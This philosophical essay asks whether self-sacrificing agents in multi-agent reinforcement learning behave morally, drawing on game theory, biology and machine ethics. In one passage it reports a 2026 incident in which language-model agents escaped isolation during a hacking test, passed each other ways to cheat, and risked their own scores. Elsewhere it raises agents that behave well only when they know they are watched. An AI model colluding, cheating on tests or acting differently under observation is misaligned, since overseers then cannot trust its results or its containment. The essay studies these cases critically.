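# When Self-Sacrifice in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Counts as Moral Behavior

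## How agents are trained together and what self-sacrifice means there

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Its uses include team video games, groups of robots and simulations of social conflict. In some of these settings, an agent does something that benefits the others but leaves it worse off, or even ends its own run. Observers readily call this "sacrifice" or "altruism". Whether those words fit depends partly on how the agents learned to act this way, and partly on what "worse off" and "moral" can mean for such an agent.

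### One agent learning from reward

With a single agent the process is fairly simple. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, which may cover all or only part of the state of its environment, and performs an *action*. The environment changes, and a function that the designers chose returns a number, the *reward*. A run of such steps, from a starting state to some end point, is an *episode*. The agent's *policy*, as *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it, is the rule that leads from its observation to its next action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

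R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

up to the last step, where R₀ is the reward at the start, R₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that come late. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37.

One common method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. Suppose the estimate for "step left" is 2. The agent steps left, collects a reward of 1, and lands in a spot where its best next action has an estimate of 3. The algorithm calculates a new value of 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97 and moves the old estimate part of the way towards it. If it moves a tenth of the distance, the estimate becomes 2.197. After many such corrections, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will mostly repeat what has earned reward before. In *Multi-agent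 Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained agents this way in simple computer games with episodes of 1,000 steps. Their agents acted entirely at random at first and still did so a tenth of the time at the end, because an agent that only repeats what has worked never discovers other actions that might work too.

Training an agent with reward does not by itself establish that the finished agent wants reward, or anything else. This is true even of a Q-learning agent, which computes predictions of reward. In other methods, the network that chooses actions need not receive the reward as an input. A separate network estimates future reward during training, and the algorithm uses those estimates to adjust the network that chooses actions.

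### Several agents, one score or many

When several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment. *FairTest* (2026), a study of fairness among such agents, explains that the next state and every agent's reward typically depend on what the whole group does. Each agent's policy also keeps changing as it learns, so a response that worked with a partner early in training may fail with the same partner later.

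The designers also have to decide how to assign rewards among the agents. Under *individual reward*, each agent has its own score. In one of the simulations in *FairTest*, for example, three predators that hunt together usually finish a chase with three different totals. Under *team reward*, every member gets the same score for the group's result. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls the shared-score setting "cooperative". It calls a setting "competitive" when one agent's gain is another's loss, and "mixed-motive" when agents have individual rewards that partly agree and partly conflict. "Cooperative" here describes a scoring rule, so agents in a cooperative setting may still be useless to one another, particularly early in training.

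When a team shares one reward, an idle agent gets exactly what its hard-working teammate gets, so the reward doesn't directly show whose actions earned it. Working that out is called *credit assignment*. Individual rewards are easier to learn from, as Du and colleagues point out, but they introduce social dilemmas, in which each agent does better by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

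### The prisoner's dilemma and its longer relatives

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Leibo and colleagues use these payoffs, with the row player's first in each cell:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The row player therefore does better by defecting in either case. The same is true for the column player, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

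More generally, a game of this kind is a social dilemma if players do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection, cooperating with a defector, or an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. Players must also have a reason to defect. This can be greed (exploiting a cooperator yields 4, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation), fear (mutual defection yields 1, more than the 0 from cooperating with a defector), or both, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

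If both players instead receive the sum of the two payoffs as a team reward, mutual cooperation yields 6, one defection yields 4, and mutual defection yields 2. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does, so the dilemma disappears even though only the scoring has changed. Under individual payoffs, a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 instead of 1. Under the team reward, the same move raises that player's score from 2 to 4.

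Real conflicts rarely come down to one move. In Gathering, a game built by Leibo and colleagues, two agents collect apples worth a reward of 1 each, and the apples grow back after a delay. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from play for a while. Hitting earns no reward, but it leaves all the apples to the agent that fired. Firing once in a thousand steps hardly makes an agent a defector, but firing constantly does, so the researchers classified whole policies by how often they used the beam. They then matched peaceful and aggressive policies against each other and entered the total rewards in a table like the one above. If such a table satisfies the conditions for a social dilemma, the game is a *sequential social dilemma*. Gathering had the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In such a game, cooperation comes in degrees, and an agent has to learn to carry it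 out over time.

### What the agent gives up

Self-sacrifice is conduct that lowers the agent's own prospects and raises those of others, by a stated measure. The measure has to be stated because several are possible and they give conflicting results.

In an escape game, one agent dies so that its teammates can get out. The whole team shares a single reward for the escape.

In a river-cleaning game, apples grow only while a shared river stays clean, and each agent scores only for the apples it eats. One agent spends its time cleaning while the others eat.

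A less clear-cut case involves language-model agents, which are large language models that use tools to act over many steps. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another during a hacking test found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some of these agents risked their own test results in experiments that gave the others information about how to cheat.

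Survival within the episode is the most visible measure, and by that measure the agent in the escape game loses everything. The result is different when measured by training reward, because the dead agent's policy can get credit for the escape along with the other agents' policies. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) observe in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that an agent removed from the game cannot receive what its group earns later, so the training method has to credit that later reward to the action that removed the agent. If the method succeeds, the policy scores higher when the agent dies for the team.

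The agent that cleans the river survives but gives up apples, and whether this counts as a loss depends on the comparison. If nobody cleaned, there would soon be no apples, so an agent that cleans a little may eat more than it would have otherwise and still eat less than its idle neighbors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes a similar case, in which an animal's act brings it 10 additional offspring and brings each animal it interacts with 20. The animal gains in absolute terms but falls behind in relative terms, and biologists disagree about whether to call the act altruistic. The time span matters too. An animal that feeds another today and gets fed in return next month has lost something in the short term but may have gained over its lifetime. For a learning agent, the natural counterpart to a lifetime is the whole episode, so going without apples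 for 50 steps is an investment if the agent eats better for the remaining 950.

In the 2026 incident, the obvious measure of an agent's sacrifice is its score on the current task. This differs from training reward, because a finished model's test score need not affect its training. Even by this measure, it is unclear whether the agents gave anything up. Wijk and colleagues quote a recruiting message telling one agent that it had no score left to lose, since it had already seen an answer, which the agents thought would disqualify it. If the message was right, the agent could wreck its own run without sacrificing any score.

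That leaves the agent's own goals, if it has any. The philosopher Mark Overvold argued in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice* that a person's self-interest is not simply whatever that person most wants to do, all things considered. If it were, every voluntary and informed act would be in the person's interest. Self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, informed and against the person's interest, so it would be logically impossible. A soldier who most wanted to save the platoon, and died doing it, would have sacrificed nothing. Treating an artificial agent's strongest goal as its interest has the same result. To speak of sacrifice at this level, one needs an account of what is good for the agent apart from what it is trying to bring about, and it is far from clear what that would be for a game-playing network.

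### The honeybee and two kinds of altruism

Biologists have studied creatures that harm themselves to help others, and that may not have inner lives, for much longer than computer scientists have. When a honeybee worker stings a large animal, the sting apparatus tears out of its body and the bee dies. (*Envenomation Leads to Venom Protein Reduction and a Recovery Period* notes that bumblebees lack this adaptation.) The detached sting keeps working and releases an alarm scent that attracts other defenders.

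*Evolutionary altruism* is behavior that lowers the actor's reproductive success and raises another's, whatever the actor's motives. The honeybee is a common example. Worker insects typically have no offspring of their own, so a worker that dies loses few or no descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the worker's whole life as altruistic, because the worker is sterile and spends its life caring for the queen's brood. Biologists also use a wider measure, inclusive fitness, which combines an animal's own reproduction with its effects on the reproduction of relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. *Appetite for self-destruction*, a study of stingless bees that die while biting intruders, explains that natural selection favors a suicidal defense if it raises inclusive fitness more than a defense the worker would survive. The same act can therefore kill the bee,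 barely affect its number of offspring, and raise its inclusive fitness.

Biologists have used a form of team reward to model how honeybees defend their colony. In *Honeybee communication during collective defence is shaped by predation*, López-Incera, Nouvian and colleagues (2021) modeled a colony as 100 reinforcement-learning agents that decide in turn whether to sting, based on the concentration of alarm scent. An agent that stings dies, but enough stings make the predator stop killing. The reward depends on how many bees in the colony are alive at the end, so the agents come to sting even though it kills them. Learning in this model represents selection over generations, not learning within a bee's lifetime.

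None of this involves caring about anyone. *Psychological altruism* is an ultimate desire for another's good, meaning one not held as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* uses practical reasoning to distinguish ultimate desires from instrumental ones. Someone who wants an espresso and believes the best one is on Main Street forms an instrumental desire to go there. Similarly, if a visitor sits with a sick aunt in order to inherit, the desire for her comfort is instrumental. It is ultimate if the visitor would want her to be comfortable even with no inheritance to gain, and for no further reason.

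Neither kind of altruism implies the other. An insect can be altruistic in the evolutionary sense without a mind capable of desires, and a parent who loves a child for the child's own sake is a psychological altruist whose care typically *increases* the parent's reproductive success. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Piccinini and Schulz hold that an ultimate desire for another's welfare counts as altruism even if it was acquired through reward, though they call this kind "non-classical" because of its origin. Artificial agents learn their policies through reward, so on this view their training history alone doesn't rule out psychological altruism. To show that an agent is altruistic in this sense, one would have to find such a desire.

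It is easy to skip that last step. Virgil wrote that bees "seek a glorious death" for their leader, and Ramirez-Moreno, Galizia and Nouvian (2025), in *Division of labour during honeybee colony defence*, trace a long line of writers who read their own ideal society into the hive. (The leader whom Virgil's bees died for was a king. Observers established only much later that it was a queen.)

### What "moral" might mean

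Some of the disagreement about self-sacrificing agents comes from the word "moral", which can mean at least three things. It can mean that an act has good effects, which even a rainstorm can have if it ends a drought. It can mean that an act is open to moral assessment, so that praise or blame would make sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that ants, which presumably have no conscious intentions, are capable of neither "real" altruism nor "real" selfishness, so they fall outside this kind of assessment. It can also mean that the agent deserves credit, which philosophers call *moral worth*. Kant held that conduct has moral worth only if the person acts from duty and not from inclination. A surgeon who operates drunk and saves the patient by luck has done something with a good effect and is open to assessment, but deserves no credit.

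Hardly anyone would dispute that an agent whose death lets its teammates escape has done them good, at least by the game's own scoring. People disagree about what more it would take to call the conduct moral, and they give three main answers. On the *behaviorist criterion*, conduct is moral if it matches what we call moral in people over a wide enough range of situations. On the *functionalist criterion*, it is moral if the internal states that produce it play the role that moral concern plays in people. On the *motivational criterion*, it is moral only if the agent acts for the right reason, such as for another's good or because the act is right.

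## The view that the conduct is enough

People judge one another by something close to the behaviorist criterion every day. A neighbor who returns lost wallets and keeps promises even when they become inconvenient gets a reputation for being good, although nobody has looked inside her head. Someone who doubted her would look at more of her conduct, such as how she treats people who can do nothing for her. Her account of her motives is also conduct, and listeners decide whether to believe it by how well it fits the rest of her behavior.

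Even brain scans are only as trustworthy as people's reports of what they feel. The philosopher John Danaher notes in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020) that neuroscientists find out which brain activity goes with pleasure by asking people in scanners what they feel.

The criterion is also practical, because someone deciding whether to deploy an artificial agent in a hospital needs a standard they can check. If conduct were moral only given some inner fact that no observation could bear on, a trustworthy agent and a treacherous one might always look the same, and nobody could use the standard to tell them apart. A behaviorist can grant that inner states exist, and even that they are what ultimately matters, while still claiming that a broad enough record of conduct settles the question as well as anything could.

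### The Moral Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (Allen, Varner and Zinser, 2000) adapts this into a Moral Turing Test, in which the conversation is only about morality. The judge might ask whether one may break a promise to a dying friend, and then press both players for their reasons. The machine passes if judges can't identify it more often than chance would allow. Guessing would average 50 correct answers in 100 conversations and reach 60 or more only about 3% of the time, so 60 correct answers would be fairly good evidence that the machine had failed. Much of the test's appeal is that researchers can run it without first settling which theory of ethics is right.

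Talking well about morality is a different skill from behaving well, and Allen and his colleagues also described a version of the test based on actions. The judge reads descriptions of what a person and a machine did, without details that would reveal which is which. A machine that always behaved better than people would be easy to identify, and so would fail. In the *comparative* version, the judge therefore says which of the two acted less morally, and the machine passes if judges don't choose it significantly more often than the person. But because the result is averaged over many cases, a machine that was slightly kinder than people in 99 cases and monstrous in one might still pass.

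An agent that plays an escape game can't hold a conversation, but it could take the comparative test. Judges could watch recordings of games, some played by a person and some by the trained agent, and they would probably rate the agent's death for its team as highly as the person's. That result isn't very impressive, since a person who sacrifices a character in a video game hasn't done anything heroic either.

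Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the test examines how an agent talks about morality, not whether it acts morally. This is a good objection to the version based on conversation, but a weaker one to the version based on actions. Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object to using imitation as the standard at all. They argue that a system could pass by deceiving the judge, by reasoning badly to acceptable answers, or while doing worse than it is capable of. They would rather have designers build systems that represent norms explicitly, so that others can verify how the systems reach their decisions. This is clearly worth having in a machine that hands out medication. But a neural network trained by trial and error usually contains no explicit list of norms to check, so anyone who wants to judge such an agent must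 either replace it with a different kind of system or rely heavily on observing its behavior.

Training makes the worry about imitation more pressing. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* proposes reinforcement learning as a way to build systems that pass, and illustrates it with a simple grid game where an agent learns to balance monetary profit against fair dealing. If trainers reward fair dealing in the same situations that judges later examine, a pass mainly shows that the training worked. Judges would learn more from situations that the trainers left out.

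### Morality without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders argued that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. To be an agent, it must be *interactive* (it and its environment act on each other), *autonomous* (it can change its own state without an outside prompt) and *adaptable* (experience can change the rules by which it changes state). In *The Ethics of Information* (2013), Floridi gives the example of a pendulum watched on video for 30 seconds, which is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable, whereas a person meets all three conditions.

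The verdict depends on which features one observes, a choice that Floridi and Sanders call the *level of abstraction*. Floridi's main illustration is a device that Donald Michie described in 1961, which learns to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). It has 304 matchboxes, one for each position in which it has to move, and the colored beads in each box stand for possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After a loss, the operator removes the beads for the moves played. After a draw, the operator returns those beads and adds one more of the same color for each, and after a win, three more. Eventually the device stops losing. Someone who watches a single game sees no adaptation, but someone who watches a long series sees the play improve, and at that level the matchboxes are an agent. Someone who can also see the beads and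 the rulebook finds only a fixed procedure, so at that level the device no longer counts as adaptable.

The same is true of the agent in the escape game. It adapts during training, but researchers often freeze a policy before they test it. An observer who saw only the test would see no adaptability and so would not count the system as an agent.

On this account, an agent counts as a *moral* agent if it can cause moral good or evil. Floridi imagines two entities, H and W, that monitor hospital patients, make flexible decisions about them and revise their procedures based on what has worked. H kills a patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is software, but readers aren't told which, and Floridi concludes that both are moral agents. He compares them to search-and-rescue dogs. The search is a game to the dog, but the dog is still the source of something good. Floridi calls such a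 source *accountable*, and reserves *responsible* for agents with the right intentions, who can deserve praise or blame. He thinks it would be ridiculous to scold an app, but people can still modify, isolate or delete one that does harm.

This notion of a moral agent is very permissive, as H's case shows. It lets us call the game agent's death good or bad, provided that escaping is really good for its software teammates, but it gives the agent no credit. Much also depends on which level of abstraction we choose. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show differences between people and computers. Floridi accepts that we have to justify the choice, but it is hard to see how we could without already having a view about what matters in a moral agent.

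Floridi and Sanders are much stricter about which agents are morally *good*. Observers set a threshold, such as how far a patient's condition may fall below the desired one. An agent is good only if all its actions stay within this threshold, so a single act of sacrifice can't establish that an agent is good.

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) rejects the idea of moral agency without a mind. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically just like a person but has no experiences. Véliz regards algorithms as functional moral zombies and argues that they cannot be autonomous or accountable, mainly because they lack sentience.

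### From moral status to moral agency

Danaher has an answer to this, though he developed it for a different question. His *ethical behaviorism* concerns moral status, which a being has if there are moral limits on how others may treat it. He argues that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that people agree has moral status, they should grant the robot the same status. This is a thesis about evidence. Danaher allows that sentience may be what ultimately gives animals and people their status, but he holds that behavior is sufficient evidence of it. People should therefore treat a zombie like anyone else, because no evidence that it lacked experiences could outweigh its behavior. By the same reasoning, Véliz's claim that algorithms feel nothing has to rest on something observable. (For a small game-playing network, a behaviorist may well agree with Véliz, since little in its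 behavior suggests feeling.)

Danaher's principle mentions "rights and duties", so extending it to moral agency is a small step, but moral agency requires more of a creature's behavior than moral status does. A mouse can show pain by squealing and pulling away, and many people grant it some moral status on that basis, though nobody expects it to keep a promise. The natural comparison for moral agency is a competent adult, whose moral conduct covers far more kinds of situation.

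The consequences of error also differ between moral status and moral agency. Danaher leans towards a generous threshold for moral status because he thinks it is worse to exclude a being that deserves concern than to include one that doesn't. But if we call an agent moral when it isn't, people may trust it with things they shouldn't, and its makers may shift blame onto it. Danaher reports the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson's concern that people could avoid responsibility for what their robots do. These risks favor a demanding threshold for moral agency.

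Faking is also harder to rule out. Danaher describes a friend who limps into the office complaining of a sore leg. If the friend is running and jumping the next day, and has complained to nobody else, the limp was probably an act. Observers can detect the fake by watching more behavior, without inspecting an inner essence. But an agent that can tell when someone is watching might behave well only then, so observers would need to see how it acts in some situations that it doesn't recognize as tests.

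*Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), a critique, argues that the theory is strongest as an inference to the best explanation, in which we credit the robot with whatever would best explain its behavior. If so, it is hard to see why we should ignore what we know about how the robot came to behave that way. Danaher discusses an objection of this kind from the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, who holds that programming already explains a robot's behavior, so there is no reason to read anything more into it. Danaher replies that selective breeding and evolution shape animals and people too. This shows that a history of design doesn't rule out moral concern, but not that concern is the best explanation in a given case. "Training credited this action with a higher score" explains the game agent's death at least as well as "it cares about its teammates", and with fewer assumptions.

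### What else the dying agent would have to do

Behaviorists argue that people call someone good because of a pattern of behavior that holds up as circumstances change, not because of a single act. If one helpful, self-destructive act were enough for moral conduct, then a household fuse that melts and saves the wiring would qualify. So would a honeybee that dies after a sting that may help its colony survive, and a script of a few lines that sends a game character to its death whenever its teammates need a way out. The behaviorist criterion excludes the fuse because its behavior shows no such pattern.

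To see what the pattern would have to include, suppose the escape game takes place in a flooding room, and the agent drowns because it stays to hold down a lever that opens the gate for its teammates. A script that sends it to the lever whenever the water rises could produce this death. So could a policy that training has fitted closely to the team's score, or something like moral concern. A behaviorist would have to watch the agent where these lead to different conduct:

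| Situation | Fixed script | Policy fitted to the team score | What people would call moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teammates are present | Drowns at the lever | Leaves, if its survival adds to the score | Leaves |
| Teammates are present but the gate is jammed, so they gain nothing | Drowns at the lever | Leaves, if its survival adds to the score | Looks for another way to help, or leaves |
| A crate could hold the lever down | Drowns at the lever | Uses the crate, if its survival adds to the score | Uses the crate |
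| A teammate faces a danger that never came up in training, such as a fire | Does nothing | Hard to predict | Tries to help |
| A stranger needs the gate open, and its escape earns the team nothing | Drowns at the lever | Leaves the stranger behind | Helps, at least if helping is cheap |
| Abandoning an injured teammate would raise the score | Goes to the lever as usual | Abandons the teammate | Goes back |

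The script saves the stranger by accident, so an agent's conduct in any single situation is weak evidence without the others. An agent that leaves the empty room and uses the crate isn't following the script, but it could have learned both behaviors from a score that counts survivors. The stranger and the injured teammate are better tests of concern, because there the score conflicts with the good of others. The behaviorist shouldn't require the agent to drown for the stranger, since few people would sacrifice themselves that way, and it would be fairer to test whether the agent gives up twenty steps to let the stranger out.

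The situations also have to be new to the agent. If trainers reward the right response in every situation, the agent may just memorize more responses. Suppose ten yes-or-no features matter, such as whether a stranger is present and whether there is a crate. These combine into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. If researchers train the agent on 200 of them and it does well in nearly all of the other 824, it can't merely be repeating memorized responses.

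The pattern of conduct needs to be broad enough to support the conclusion one wants to draw. In the flooding room, no agent can make a promise, tell a lie or apologize. A perfect record there might justify calling the agent's rescues moral, but it would be little evidence of how the agent would behave where it could do these things.

Requiring good conduct across a wide range of situations can't exclude every system that some would deny is moral. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out in 1981 that a machine could in principle pass a conversation test of any fixed length by looking up stored replies, and argued that such a machine would not be intelligent. A moral version would store an action for every situation. The behaviorist can answer that nobody could build one for a world of realistic size, since even 40 yes-or-no features give about 1.1 trillion situations. But anyone who would refuse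 to call the lookup table moral, even if it existed and behaved perfectly, agrees with the functionalist that it matters how conduct is produced.

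## The view that the right internal organization is needed

Functionalists think the lookup table lacks moral concern because, although it holds the right action for every situation, nothing in it keeps track of how anyone is faring. Functionalism began as a general view about minds, which defines a mental state by the job it does. Pain, for example, is the state that injury typically causes and that leads to wincing, a wish for relief and more care next time. On this view, anything with a state that does this job is in pain, whether it has nerves or circuits. Similarly, an agent has moral concern if something inside it tracks others' interests, weighs them against its own costs and guides its action accordingly.

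To see the appeal of this view, imagine two agents in the flooding room that both hold down the lever until they drown. One has learned to go to the lever when the water is high. The other estimates how much danger each teammate is in, and goes to the lever when the estimate is high and it has no safer way to help. If the teammates had diving gear, the second agent's estimate would fall and it would leave. Someone who knew how the agents worked could predict this without seeing it happen. Researchers could also set the estimate to zero while the teammates were still in danger, and see whether the agent left the lever. This would show whether the estimate had been causing it to stay.

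Knowing how a system works can also reveal faults that don't show in its past behavior. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) describes a "Goodman agent" that stores years as two digits. It does good until the end of 1999 and harm from then on, because it treats later dates as earlier ones. Someone could watch it for thirty years before 2000 and see nothing wrong, but a programmer could quickly find the fault by inspecting it.

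Functionalists don't think moral behavior requires neurons. Few people think brain chemistry matters to a person's kindness except through its effect on what the person notices, wants and does.

### How much organization is enough

In 2006, Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth, distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. An *ethical impact agent* has good or bad effects, intended or not, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, decide what to do, and resolve conflicts between principles. A *full ethical agent* can make ethical judgments and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

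The agent that dies in the escape game is an ethical impact agent if its teammates' escape is good. It may also be an implicit ethical agent, since its designers chose a team score to make it cooperate. Its death doesn't show that it is an explicit ethical agent.

Moor recommends that researchers aim for explicit ethical agents, which act *from* ethics and not just in accordance with it. That sounds like functionalism, but his definition also admits an agent that merely acts as if it had general principles. A behaviorist could accept that part of the definition, but a functionalist would want the agent to actually have the principles.

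Moor also argues that such an agent needn't be conscious. A chess program plays chess without being conscious because it receives the necessary information and processes it well. The analogy is limited, because the rules of chess settle what counts as winning whether or not the program cares, while in ethics, whether caring matters is part of the dispute.

Moor suggests that people need free will to resist temptation and self-interest, and asks why engineers couldn't build robots that are more like angels. Perhaps they could, but an agent with no interests of its own would have nothing to weigh against the good of others, so it might be extremely helpful without ever sacrificing anything. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, rejects Moor's whole scale of ethical agents, arguing that the "weaker" ones are not agents at all.

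In their 2008 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen (one of the designers of the Moral Turing Test) offered a more graded picture, which places machines along two dimensions, autonomy and sensitivity to values. A gun with a childproof lock is low on both. It has only *operational morality*, because its designers foresaw the problem and solved it in advance. People are high on both. Machines with *functional morality* fall in between, because they can assess some morally significant features of a situation themselves and respond to them. An autopilot has considerable autonomy but little sensitivity to values, whereas a program that advises doctors on ethical problems may have some sensitivity but almost no autonomy. Game-playing agents act for a thousand steps without supervision, so it is much harder to say whether they are sensitive to values than whether they are autonomous.

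### Goals and values in a learning agent

An agent needs goals before it can weigh others' interests against them. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that reinforcement learning is the kind of process that produces goals. He compares it with supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples such as correctly labeled photographs. Both kinds of system learn to give different outputs for different inputs, but reinforcement learning also takes into account how an output affects what happens next. For example, moving towards a door gives an agent a new view of the room and new options, and training favors the move if it tends to increase reward over the rest of the episode. Butlin counts the resulting system as an agent because it exploits the effects of its own actions.

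In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further, arguing that systems that use a model of their environment to search through possible futures can do something that it may be reasonable to call acting for reasons. A Q-learning agent only looks up its estimates, so it doesn't search possible futures. An agent with a model could predict that letting go of the lever will close the gate and drown its teammates. But if it ranks these futures only by predicted score, it may treat the drowning just as it would treat the loss of some apples.

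The philosopher Julia Haas starts from human psychology. The grid game about fair dealing in *Passing the Moral Turing Test* is part of a proposal to use reinforcement learning to study moral cognition in people and then apply the findings to machines. The proposal rests on the idea that minds are *evaluative*, meaning that much of what they do is assign values to options and learn from the results. If evidence supports this idea, the question of whether artificial agents can have moral cognition is open again, according to *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help in designing moral AI*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a seminar by Haas.

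Haas uses the ultimatum game, an economic experiment, as the benchmark for fairness. One player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often give up money to reject low offers. Haas grants that the game tracks fairness but does not explain how fairness works. An artificial agent that made the same offers as people would pass a behavioral test, but researchers would still have to find out whether it reached those offers in a similar way.

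### Agents with moral rewards

The most direct way to build moral concern into a learning agent seems to be to reward it for being moral. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with several moral theories. Their agents played in pairs for 10,000 rounds, learned by Q-learning, and observed only the two moves of the previous round. The researchers repeated each pairing 100 times. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 4 and the cooperator received 1.

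A selfish agent learned from these payoffs directly. The others learned from rewards that the researchers had modeled on utilitarianism, on duty-based (deontological) ethics, and on the virtues of kindness and equality. The equality reward for each round was

1 − |own payoff − other's payoff| / (own payoff + other's payoff)

so equal payoffs earned 1, and a split of 4 and 1 earned 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

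| Agent | Reward in each round | What it learned to do against a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff | Defect |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs | Cooperate |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the other cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | Cooperate |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | Cooperate |
| Equality | The formula above | Defect |

A sixth agent, whose reward gave equal weight to kindness and equality, behaved almost exactly like the kindness agent.

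In the prisoner's dilemma, the utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed agents always cooperated with one another. The selfish agent exploited all four in every run. The equality agent defected against the selfish agent every time and exploited the four cooperative agents in 15–20% of runs, though with longer training it slowly began to cooperate with them. This behavior fits its formula, which rewards mutual defection as much as mutual cooperation because both give the players equal payoffs.

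Tennant and colleagues also used two other dilemmas. In the volunteer's dilemma, both players do worst if both defect. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation gives the highest reward, but cooperating with a defector gives the lowest. The same four agents never defected in either game. Even the selfish agent reached mutual cooperation with them in over 40% of runs of the volunteer's dilemma and over 55% of runs of the stag hunt.

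The utilitarian agent's reward was the total payoff, yet the deontological, kindness and mixed agents produced totals just as high. So four reward functions based on quite different ideas of morality led to the same conduct. A behaviorist would judge the four agents alike, at least within these games, but a functionalist has to examine their internal organization.

Each agent learns only eight numbers, one for each action after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.9, steady mutual cooperation is worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 to the utilitarian agent and 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 to the kindness agent. Both agents cooperate because the number for cooperating is higher, and neither has a number for how the other player is doing.

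The utilitarian reward depends on the other player's payoff as well as the agent's, but the researchers' formula weighs the two by adding them together, and the agent receives only the total. If the agent cooperates with a defector, the total is 1 + 4 = 5. If it exploits a cooperator, the total is 4 + 1 = 5. The agent therefore gets the same reward for making a sacrifice as for taking advantage of one.

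The deontological agent's reward penalizes defection only after the other player has cooperated. Once the other player has defected, both actions earn 0, and because the agent can always avoid later penalties, its estimates for both actions stay at exactly 0. Its cooperation with a selfish agent therefore can't come from the norm and presumably comes from how the program breaks ties.

Suppose the researchers stopped the training and changed the payoffs so that "cooperating" now hurt the other player. All four agents would keep doing it. If training resumed, the utilitarian agent would eventually switch to the other action, while the kindness agent would still collect 5 points for each harmful move. The difference between these two agents lies in the training process. If we count that process as part of the agent, the utilitarian agent does respond to others' interests, though slowly. But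 it loses any sensitivity that training provided once researchers freeze the policy.

### The problem of the designer's labels

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized colleagues who named a part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then took it to understand things. He suggested giving such parts meaningless names, like G0034, and seeing whether anyone could still tell what they did. Without its labels, the kindness agent is hard to recognize as kind, because all that remains is an agent that gets 5 points for pressing one of two buttons. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their agents implement very simplified forms of ethical systems, but calling this agent kind seems to go beyond simplification, since nothing in its reward refers to anyone else's good.

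In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) try to say when moral words apply to a reinforcement learner. Calling an action right or good presupposes a standard, and morality is a different standard from self-interest. A single reward function is most naturally read as the agent's self-interest, so they argue that the moral standard needs its own reward function. Given such a function, an action with a positive moral reward is morally good, at least considered on its own, and the morally right policy is the one that earns the most moral reward overall.

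Knoks and Slavkovik apply this to a version of Pac-Man in which other researchers had taught the agent not to eat ghosts. The agent's reward combined ordinary game points with penalties that were meant to be moral, so Knoks and Slavkovik find no principled basis for calling any of its behavior moral. The same seems to apply to the escape game, where one team score covers everything. But the designers could easily rename the team score "moral reward", and it would be strange if the new name made the agent's death a moral act.

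Having a separate function is not enough, because a reward function represents morality only if its designers have got morality right. Another of their examples is a 2016 design by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them, but can ask a companion first. The reward is 1 for baking when baking is "ethical" and 3 for killing when killing is. The agent learns to ask and then do whichever is called for. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that this implies killing the three people is sometimes morally right. They rightly call the moral theory behind this "very odd", but the mathematics doesn't rule it out.

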